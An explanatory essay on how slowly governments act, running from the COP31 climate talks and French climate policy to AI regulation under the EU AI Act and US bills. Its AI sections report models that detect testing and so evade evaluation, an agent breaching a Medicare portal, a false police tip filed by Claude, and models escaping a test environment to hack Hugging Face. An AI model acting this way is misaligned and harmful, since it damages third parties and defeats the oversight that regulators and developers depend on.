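Accounts of who caused the failure differ. The European Parliament Research Service's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group of oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia and joined by Russia, for keeping any language on fossil fuels out of the text. It reports that more than 130 parties refused a text without such language. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for threatening to walk out. Relying partly on unnamed sources, they report that more than 100 developing countries did not support putting the roadmap in the text.

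With 198 parties, those two groups must overlap by at least 32 countries if both counts are right. Some governments may have wanted the Dubai wording repeated without endorsing a new roadmap, or one side may have exaggerated its support. The countries that formally blocked the Antalya text were mostly those wanting stronger action. The consensus requirement let them reject a deal they considered worse than nothing, as it had let oil exporters keep out wording they opposed.

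### Would voting help?

In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention so that a large majority could decide as a last resort. In Antalya, the parties again put that proposal on hold. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026), a newsletter that campaigns for voting, describes the other proposals. Tuvalu, supported by Monaco, wanted a working group to examine the options, and the Arab Group opposed it. The Environmental Integrity Group, which includes Mexico, proposed adopting the draft voting rule and holding conferences every two or three years. Panama demanded decisions by simple majority when consensus fails (Goodfellow, *The COP We Need #6*, 2026). The parties could not agree on how to make decisions, so the item automatically moved to the next conference.

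A vote might not have produced the result reformers wanted. Health Policy Watch reports that over 100 countries, a majority, declined to support the roadmaps in Belém. The draft two-thirds rule would require 132 votes for a decision if every party voted. Supporters of fossil fuel wording in Antalya would have had barely enough votes, even by the European Parliament researchers' count.

Voting also couldn't make the losing side cut emissions. Members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals can tighten its existing controls by a two-thirds vote, but most COP decisions set goals that each country pursues as it chooses. China produces 32% of fossil emissions, so a decision it rejected would achieve little even if 150 smaller countries voted for it. Voting could still shorten negotiations and give governments and investors a clearer signal.

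Coalitions of countries can already act without waiting for the rest. Around 80 countries signed a pledge in Antalya that electricity should supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. But the countries with the most to lose from a transition can stay out of such pledges.

### How much of the delay was deliberation?

Governments negotiated the 1992 UN climate convention in about 15 months. Annual fossil emissions are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990, so most of the delay came after governments had agreed to address climate change.

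Some of that time brought useful evidence. Scientists became much surer that people were causing the warming, but they learned less about how severe it would be. In 1979, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and didn't narrow it to between 2.5 and 4°C until 2021.

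The cost of electricity from new large solar plants also fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2020. Prices fell largely because governments and companies bought panels and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply. If everyone had waited for solar power to become cheap before buying it, the price would have fallen much later.

Obstruction by affected industries explains more of the delay. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that between 63% and 83% of the projections made by the oil company's own scientists from 1977 to 2003 were accurate. The company publicly emphasised uncertainty for much of that time, although its executives had little need to deliberate further about whether the planet would warm.

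In 2009, the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate never passed it. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimates that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost of $60 billion in climate damage. Meng and Rode used share prices to estimate which companies would gain or lose from the bill, then compared these estimates with spending on lobbying. Their result depends on how well investors understood the bill, but it shows that lobbying can be a major obstacle without being the only one.

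States also have a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, 2% of it in that country. The country pays $50 to avoid a $4 loss, although the world gains a net $150. The US Senate showed this concern in 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that required cuts from rich countries but not from developing ones.

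In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) doubt that free-riding is the main problem. They argue that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and that conflict between domestic winners and losers from climate policy explains more. Governments might still have done more if they had trusted others to follow, but this is hard to observe.

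Elections give politicians another reason to wait, because the costs of climate policy often come before the benefits. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters need even more patience to support climate policy, and many of the people it protects live abroad or are not yet born.

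The delays caused by slow procedure are clearest in construction. Developers began planning SunZia, a power line to carry wind energy from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and started building it in 2023. Reviews and disputes over the route took up part of that time. These can protect wildlife and local people, but the delay can also keep a fossil fuel plant running longer.

Procedure and obstruction also reinforce each other. The 2009 bill needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, which gave opponents more opportunities to stop it. Nobody can divide the lost decades precisely among these causes, but there is little evidence that governments spent most of them deliberating.

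### The case for authoritarian climate policy

In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith argue that democracy itself is the problem, because elected governments cannot restrain consumption when voters and businesses want more of it. They would give power to a trained elite of experts, and they cite Singapore as evidence that authoritarian government can be competent.

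Mark Beeson's *The coming of environmental authoritarianism* (2010) predicts that environmental damage will strengthen authoritarian rule in parts of Asia where it is already long established. Beeson also suggests that a "good" authoritarianism, in which governments forbid unsustainable behaviour, may become necessary.

Ross Mittiga makes a more careful argument in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022). In his account, a government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its people safe and meet their essential needs. Contingent legitimacy depends on further standards, such as democratic procedure and respect for rights. Mittiga argues that safety comes first when the two conflict, and that most people accepted this when governments restricted movement during the pandemic. On this view, a legitimate government might censor climate disinformation or bar people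 with close ties to polluting industries from public office if climate change became dangerous enough.

This argument would justify authoritarian measures only if they were necessary to keep people safe, and it includes no evidence that they would work. In *Rejecting Eco-Authoritarianism, Again* (2015), Dan Shahar replies to the wider school of thought, arguing that an authoritarian system would be unattractive even to someone very pessimistic about the environment. A ruler whom voters can't remove has no special reason to care about the climate, and may depend on the support of the same industries that obstruct elected governments. Censorship could also silence the scientists and journalists who report that a policy is failing.

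China's experience shows both the benefits and the risks of acting quickly. China is deploying renewable energy and electric vehicles faster than any other country, and the Global Carbon Project attributes to it half of the emissions these technologies avoid worldwide. But in 2017, Chinese officials hastily ordered millions of northern households to stop heating with coal without finding out whether the order could be carried out. There was not yet enough gas to replace the coal, so some homes and schools went without heat, and in December the government let people burn coal again.

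### Is climate change an emergency?

Arguments for exceptional powers often rely on the word "emergency", which more than 2,000 governments and local authorities have used in climate declarations since 2016. Maloy (2024), in *Beyond Crisis and Emergency*, objects to the word because climate change built up gradually over generations and has no clear end. An emergency begins suddenly and calls for an immediate reaction to limit the damage. A crisis is close to a turning point, after which things settle down for better or worse. Maloy instead calls climate change an "epic", a long ordeal with obscure origins and an uncertain outcome.

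Temporary emergency powers are poorly suited to an ordeal of that length. Maloy also thinks the change of wording removes two common arguments for democracy, that it responds well to emergencies and that it finds better ways out of crises. He instead stresses ordinary citizens' ability to adapt to lasting disorder.

Maloy probably overstates how slow the process is when he writes that today's emissions will have most of their effect only after a couple of decades. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*, give a median of about ten years from an emission to its maximum warming, although seas and ice sheets respond for centuries. Climate change is also urgent without being sudden, because the budget arithmetic makes an early start valuable even though nothing dramatic happens in the year when a government fails to start. Maloy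 accepts that climate change is urgent in this general sense.

### Promises and emissions

In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, Bättig and Bernauer (2009) studied 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They found that more democratic countries made stronger political commitments, such as joining climate treaties and meeting their reporting duties, but democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous.

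Corruption may explain part of this gap. Marina Povitkina's *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (2018) examined 144 countries between 1970 and 2011 and found that more democratic countries had lower carbon dioxide emissions than authoritarian ones only where corruption was low. A corrupt government can pass a strict law to satisfy voters and then take bribes from companies that break it.

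Lindvall and Karlsson (2023) reviewed this literature in *Exploring the democracy-climate nexus* and found the same split, with fairly consistent evidence that democracies adopt more ambitious policies and more mixed evidence that they emit less. Emissions also depend heavily on income, industry and natural resources. A rich democracy may emit more than a poor autocracy because its people own more cars, or may appear to emit less because it imports its steel. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that autocracies perform better, but it also doesn't show that democracy by itself reduces emissions.

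### Two policies that moved too quickly

In January 2007, the European Commission proposed that biofuels should supply 10% of the EU's transport fuel by 2020. National leaders endorsed the target two months later. Crops absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, so burning fuel made from them seemed to add little to the atmosphere. But if farmers use existing fields to grow fuel, someone elsewhere may clear forest to grow the food those fields would have produced.

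Searchinger and colleagues estimated in *Science* in February 2008 that this effect made American maize ethanol almost twice as bad for the climate as petrol over 30 years, instead of 20% better. In April, the European Environment Agency's scientific committee recommended suspending the 10% target. The EU still wrote the target into law a year later, broadening it to include other renewable energy, and postponed the question of land clearance. A 2015 study for the Commission by Valin and colleagues estimated that land clearance alone made palm oil biodiesel well over twice as polluting as fossil diesel.

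The EU capped fuels from food crops in 2015 and decided in 2018 to phase out the riskiest ones by 2030. Leaders had taken two months to commit to the target, but the first binding correction came seven years after the warnings. More study before March 2007 might have prevented the mistake, but a law that allowed quick revision would also have limited the damage.

The French fuel tax failed for a different reason. France had introduced a carbon tax in 2014, and in December 2017 its parliament approved faster increases, from €44.60 a tonne in 2018 to €86.20 in 2022. Economists generally regard such a tax as a cheap way to cut emissions. But diesel prices rose by about 23% in a year, mostly because of the oil market, and the government had recently cut taxes on wealth. In November 2018, more than 280,000 people wearing yellow safety vests blocked roads across the country. The government cancelled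 the next increase within three weeks, and the rate was still €44.60 in 2025.

Returning the revenue to citizens might have helped, but trust was low by then. In *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, Douenne and Fabre (2022) found that about 70% of French people would reject a carbon tax even if the government shared the revenue equally among all adults. Most overestimated how much they would lose. Consultation in 2017 could have revealed the anger of people who had no alternative to driving, and a year of it would have delayed the tax much less than it has been delayed since.

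### The French citizens' convention

President Emmanuel Macron responded to the protests with a national debate and then a citizens' convention on climate. Organisers selected 150 people by lot to represent the population and asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | Macron announces the convention |
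| October 2019 | The citizens meet for the first time |
| June 2020 | They deliver 149 proposals |
| August 2021 | The Climate and Resilience Law takes effect |

The citizens took less than nine months to learn the subject, question experts and agree on their proposals, even though strikes and the pandemic interrupted them. The government and parliament took another 14 months to pass the main law. The citizens proposed compulsory insulation of homes, limits on advertising for polluting products and a crime of "ecocide", but they did not revive the carbon tax whose failure had led to the convention.

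Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. He rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and the government weakened many others. The citizens wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which ended flights on only three routes. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording.

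The number of proposals that survived depends on how people count the weakened ones. The environmental news site Reporterre judged in 2021 that the government had kept about a tenth of the proposals intact and rejected more than half. When the citizens met again that February to assess the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

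## Advanced AI: laws that take years, capabilities that change in months

The French citizens' convention and the law that followed it took 22 months, and the climate problem changed little in that time. AI developers can replace their best systems several times in the same period, so a law on AI may cover products that few people still use but not the ones that replaced them.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

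The legal scholar Gary Marchant described the pacing problem in 2011. He argued that laws tend to assume technology will stay roughly the same, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at revising them. For example, storing data was expensive in 1986, so a US law passed that year treated emails left on a company's server for more than 180 days as abandoned and let investigators obtain them without a warrant. People later began keeping years of private emails online, but Congress left the rule in the statute.

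New products also spread faster than they used to. *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Tekla Emborg, Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months.

David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Carmakers designed engines around leaded petrol, for example, and most countries took decades to phase it out after doctors had shown that lead was poisoning children.

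A faster parliament would reduce the pacing problem, but it could not foresee harms any better, so it would still face Collingridge's dilemma. In the invented example below, regulators can write a rule for a new kind of AI product in its first, third or sixth year. They know more if they act later, but businesses then pay more to comply.

| When the rule comes | Chance that it is wrong | Cost of complying | Expected total if a wrong rule costs 60 | Expected total if a wrong rule costs 20 |
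|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50% | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| Year 3 | 25% | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Year 6 | 10% | 45 | 51 | 47 |

Regulators should wait until the third year if a wrong rule would do a lot of harm, but act in the first year if they could easily correct it, even though they would then have only an even chance of getting it right. The table leaves out any harm the product does before the rule is in place, which would be another reason to act early.

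### Slow evidence and ageing thresholds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It finds that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

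The evidence arrives slowly partly because developers hold most of it. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, and outside researchers cannot afford to build their own. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so a test before release may miss a dangerous ability. In the earlier model of the best time to decide, these conditions lower the learning rate, so a government learns less by waiting.

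Legislators can also pick a measure of danger that goes out of date. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and places stricter duties on its developer, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The amount of computing used in training is much easier to measure than danger. But the threshold counts only that computing, and developers now also improve their models through inference-time scaling, which means letting a finished model do more computing before it answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that this method may make such thresholds less effective.

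More efficient training also weakens the threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year, while the largest training runs grow about 4.5-fold. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, and the European Commission could start enforcing it in August 2026. If both rates held for those 32 months, a developer could use about an eighteenth of the computing to match a model that had been right at the threshold, and so escape the presumption. The threshold would still catch the most powerful models, because the largest runs would have grown more than fiftyfold, but it would miss more and more models that would have alarmed the negotiators in 2023.

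The Act lets the Commission change the threshold or apply the stricter duties to a particular model below it, but this helps only if officials notice the model in time.

### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, and did not define general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had to make the law cover models that could serve almost any purpose. Emborg reports that the rules for the most powerful models were still hotly contested in the last weeks of negotiation.

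The table combines these dates with the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What happened | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
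| February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models have duties, but the Commission cannot yet enforce them | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk systems (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems inside regulated products (originally August 2027) | 87 |

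For general-purpose models, the fairest date to measure from is the release of ChatGPT, which made the need for rules obvious. Negotiators agreed on those rules about 12 months later, but another 32 months passed before anyone could enforce them. Lawmakers deliberately built in most of that second delay to give companies and regulators time to prepare. Shortening the preparation would have brought enforcement forward much more than shortening the debate.

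The preparation ran late. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, then published the first standard in October 2026. The rest are still unfinished. National governments were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had named a contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

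The EU responded by postponing the duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment delayed the duties by 16 months for most high-risk systems and by 12 months for those inside regulated products. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the original Act demanded too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

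The amendment took seven months, compared with 39 for the Act. It also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, this is the ninth practice the Act prohibits, and the ban took effect in December 2026. EU institutions can evidently change AI law within a year when the change is narrow and most governments want it.

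In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address the risks of cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). But the unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

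### Eight months on one test

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

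The model got that score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Even these lower figures represent a very large change in eight months. Eight months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Parliament and the Council had not yet settled their negotiating positions.

Test scores exaggerate sudden change, though. If all the tasks in a test are about equally hard, a model slightly too weak for them scores close to zero, and a slightly stronger one may solve nearly all of them, even if the underlying ability grew steadily. Skill at unfamiliar games is also not a danger in itself. The result matters to legislators mainly because it shows how quickly a statement about what AI cannot do may become false. A bill drafted in March 2026 on the assumption that models could not work out an unfamiliar task would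 have been out of date before most legislatures could pass it.

### Bills in the US Congress

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on advanced AI at the beginning of December 2026. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Senate had three AI bills that same week and no timetable for voting on any of them, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

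*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were pending by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Who tests the models | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
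| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Rep. Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards and accept liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but they think its biggest problem is time. The Commerce Secretary could order a company to halt almost as soon as the law passed, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the president signed it immediately, they would begin in July 2028. That is a best case, because bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January.

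An eighteen-month wait is more than twice as long as AI models took to go from failing ARC-AGI-3 to mastering most of it, but some of the wait is useful. A new regulator needs time to hire people who can evaluate advanced models and to write the standards that companies must meet. The EU set dates for its high-risk duties before the standards existed and then had to move the dates. The SAFE AI Act handles this better than a single starting date would, because the power to stop something obviously dangerous takes effect before the detailed rules.

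The executive has moved faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and they describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. This division of labour resembles Hamilton's and carries a risk he knew well, that a later president can cancel an earlier one's orders. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

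### Incidents that governments hear about late

All these laws depend on someone noticing when an AI system does harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

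In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. Anthropic took about two months to find and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026, and other press reports). After investigating this and similar cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

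Delays like these matter more than the harm in either case suggests, because the same fault can keep causing harm until somebody finds it. If a faulty agent took one harmful action a week, a two-month delay would allow about eight more. The number could be far higher if many copies of the model were running at once.

A legal deadline for reporting would shorten only part of the delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline would not have helped with a tip that nobody at the company had noticed. The law also covers only severe incidents, which would probably exclude a false tip that harmed nobody. Finding such cases sooner requires better monitoring of what agents do. Reporting deadlines are more useful when a company knows about a problem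 but would rather not publicise it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups complained in a September 2026 letter to the Senate that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

The first test of the EU's new powers shows that time can pass even after a public warning. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post".

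The Commission's powers began on 2 August. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, about half a year after the disclosure. One difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The legislators had concentrated on the dangers of AI products that people buy and use, but these models caused damage before release.

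### A century of technology in a decade

Law already lags behind AI at roughly its recent pace of development. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the gap could become much wider. They think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

Their argument starts from the growth of the world's research effort, which for humans is about 4% a year. They estimate the growth of AI research effort by multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing hardware available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Developers could therefore run about 25 times as many equally able AI researchers each year as the year before. This growth hardly affects the world's total research effort while AI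 does little of it, but once AI does as much research as people do, another year of growth would multiply the total about 13-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to hit limits on electricity and other resources after growing another 10,000-fold, and they allow for slower progress over the coming decade than in recent years. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less.

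If advanced AI made events move ten times faster, human brains, elections and parliamentary calendars would still keep their old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last hundred years with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. If thought and debate sped up just as much, history would take the same course in less time.

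The AI Act took 63 months to get from proposal to enforcement. If technology moved ten times faster, those 63 months would contain more than 50 years of change at the old pace, about as much as separates the first moon landing from ChatGPT. A legislature would have to write rules for inventions as remote as chatbots were in 1969.

Some of the decisions would also be hard to reverse. The paper's examples include new weapons of mass destruction, a small group using AI to seize power, and the legal rights of digital minds. AI advisers might help people decide, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think some choices cannot wait for them. An agreement to share power, for instance, may be possible only before anyone knows who will have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start designing institutions and procedures now.

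The weakest step is the one from research effort to progress. Discoveries tend to become harder to make as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. A very large increase in effort could make up for that, but not for stages of research that cannot be sped up. If experiments take up a fifth of a project's time and cannot be hurried, the project can become at most five times as fast, however much thinking AI contributes. For a tenfold speed-up, such stages must take up less than a tenth of the time.

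### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

This acceleration should appear first in AI research, because much of the work is writing code and running experiments on computers. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

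In an interview published on 29 November, senior Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements are hard to reconcile. Things may have changed in the weeks between them, since Google released several models that autumn. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant that AI contributes a lot to progress, which could be true even if progress is no faster than before, because each improvement may need more work than the last. The October report deserves more weight for now because it rests on measurements, while the interview rests on one executive's judgement.

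But if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about growth, even an accurate report of no speed-up is little help in predicting the next few years. The table below uses their growth rates and starts with AI doing 2% as much research as people.

| Year | Human research effort | AI research effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| 1 | 104 | 50 | 154 |
| 2 | 108 | 1,250 | 1,358 |

At the start, AI's contribution would be almost impossible to detect in the pace of progress. Two years later, the total would be 13 times as large. A government that waited for clear evidence of acceleration before starting on a law might have about a year left, and the AI Act took more than three years to enter into force. Early exponential growth in an epidemic poses the same problem, but epidemiologists have watched many epidemics grow, whereas nobody has seen AI take over research, and the 25-fold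 rate may not hold. The table is a reason to prepare for fast acceleration, but only weak evidence that it will happen.

### Slow procedure or lack of will?

Bengio and colleagues point to competition as a reason governments have done so little about advanced AI, and it may matter more than procedure. A company that delays a release for extra testing can lose customers to a less cautious rival. If it is two months ahead of its rivals, it would lose its lead by testing for three more months. Governments face a similar choice, because many see AI as economically and strategically important and fear that other countries will not adopt comparable safety measures.

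Political priorities and disagreements explain some of the dates better than slow procedure does. The EU needed only seven months to postpone its high-risk duties, and Raposo notes that the language around the change focused on cutting burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness. Emborg reports that companies lobbied to exempt the most powerful general-purpose models from the AI Act, and that opponents often dismiss slowing the technology as impossible or strategically unwise. In the US House, the majority's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor, so when 11 bills clear committee and none gets a floor vote, either the leaders have other priorities or the members disagree.

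California's legislature handled two similar AI safety bills at about the same speed. It passed SB 1047 within seven months in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the narrower SB 53. The one-year delay came from the governor's disagreement with the first bill, so faster drafting and debate would not have prevented it.

Governments that can act quickly have not always acted quickly against the largest dangers. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT and three years before the EU could enforce its own. The rules deal mainly with the content AI services may provide to the public, and they exempt systems not offered to the public in China, which would include a dangerous model kept inside a laboratory.

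Political will and procedure are still hard to separate, because political will can fade before a slow legislature acts. Public anger about an incident may last a few months, which is enough time to pass a law in California but perhaps not in Congress, where most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A slower process also gives companies more time to lobby. Faster procedure would therefore help most when a majority already wants to act. It would do little to counter competitive pressure, because a government that fears falling behind can also use it to remove safety rules.

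### What a faster law would have missed

If the EU had passed its 2021 proposal for the AI Act within a year, the law would have contained no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiations were still going on when ChatGPT appeared, so by luck lawmakers had a chance to cover the technology that now worries them most. The EU could also have passed the original text in 2022 and amended it in 2023. That would have given people some protection sooner, but governments would have had to be willing to reopen a law they had just finished.

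A law can be hard to change once it is in force, because companies have paid to comply with it and officials have built their work around its categories. This is why Bengio and colleagues warn that early action can entrench ineffective measures. The AI Act still sorts most systems by purpose, as the Commission proposed in 2021. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models but kept that scheme, and the omnibus changed the Act's dates but not its structure.

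Laws can be revised faster if officials can change parts of them without a new act of parliament. In 2023, the European Parliament wanted to let the Commission add whole new areas to the list of high-risk uses, while the Commission's proposal allowed it to change only the uses within each area. Emborg favours broad delegation but warns that it could weaken the EU's democratic legitimacy, because the Commission would decide matters that elected representatives normally debate. The Parliament and the Council would keep some control, since either can object to a change before it takes effect or take the power back.

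## Deciding in advance and revising later

A government that waits for a danger to appear before working out a response has to deliberate while the harm grows. Governments can act sooner without deliberating less if they do some of the thinking beforehand, or if they act on a first answer and reconsider it later.

### Trigger rules and false alarms

A trigger rule commits someone in advance to a stated action once a stated condition occurs. The people who write the rule can debate the condition for months because the delay is not yet causing deaths. When the danger comes, someone only has to check whether the condition has been met.

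A looser condition for responding leads to fewer late responses but more false alarms. In the invented example below, a health ministry expects one real pandemic in a decade and many small outbreaks that fade away. Reacting too late to the pandemic causes a loss of 100.

| Cases needed to trigger a response | False alarms per decade | Chance of reacting too late | Expected loss if a false alarm costs 1 | Expected loss if a false alarm costs 5 |
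|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 5% | 17 | 65 |
| 100 | 4 | 20% | 24 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 60% | 61 | 65 |

If false alarms do little harm, the ministry should respond to the first ten cases and accept about one false alarm a year. If they do five times as much harm, it should wait for 100 cases. A ministry can therefore use a looser trigger for a small first step, such as sending a testing team, and a stricter one for larger steps.

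### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Money to fight the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa arrived slowly, so the World Bank set up a fund that would pay out automatically next time. In 2017, it sold bonds to investors and made similar contracts with reinsurers. Donor countries paid the investors for taking the risk, at 11.5% on the riskier bonds, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). If a pandemic met the payout conditions, the investors would lose their money and the world's poorest countries would receive it.

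The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus:

- Twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

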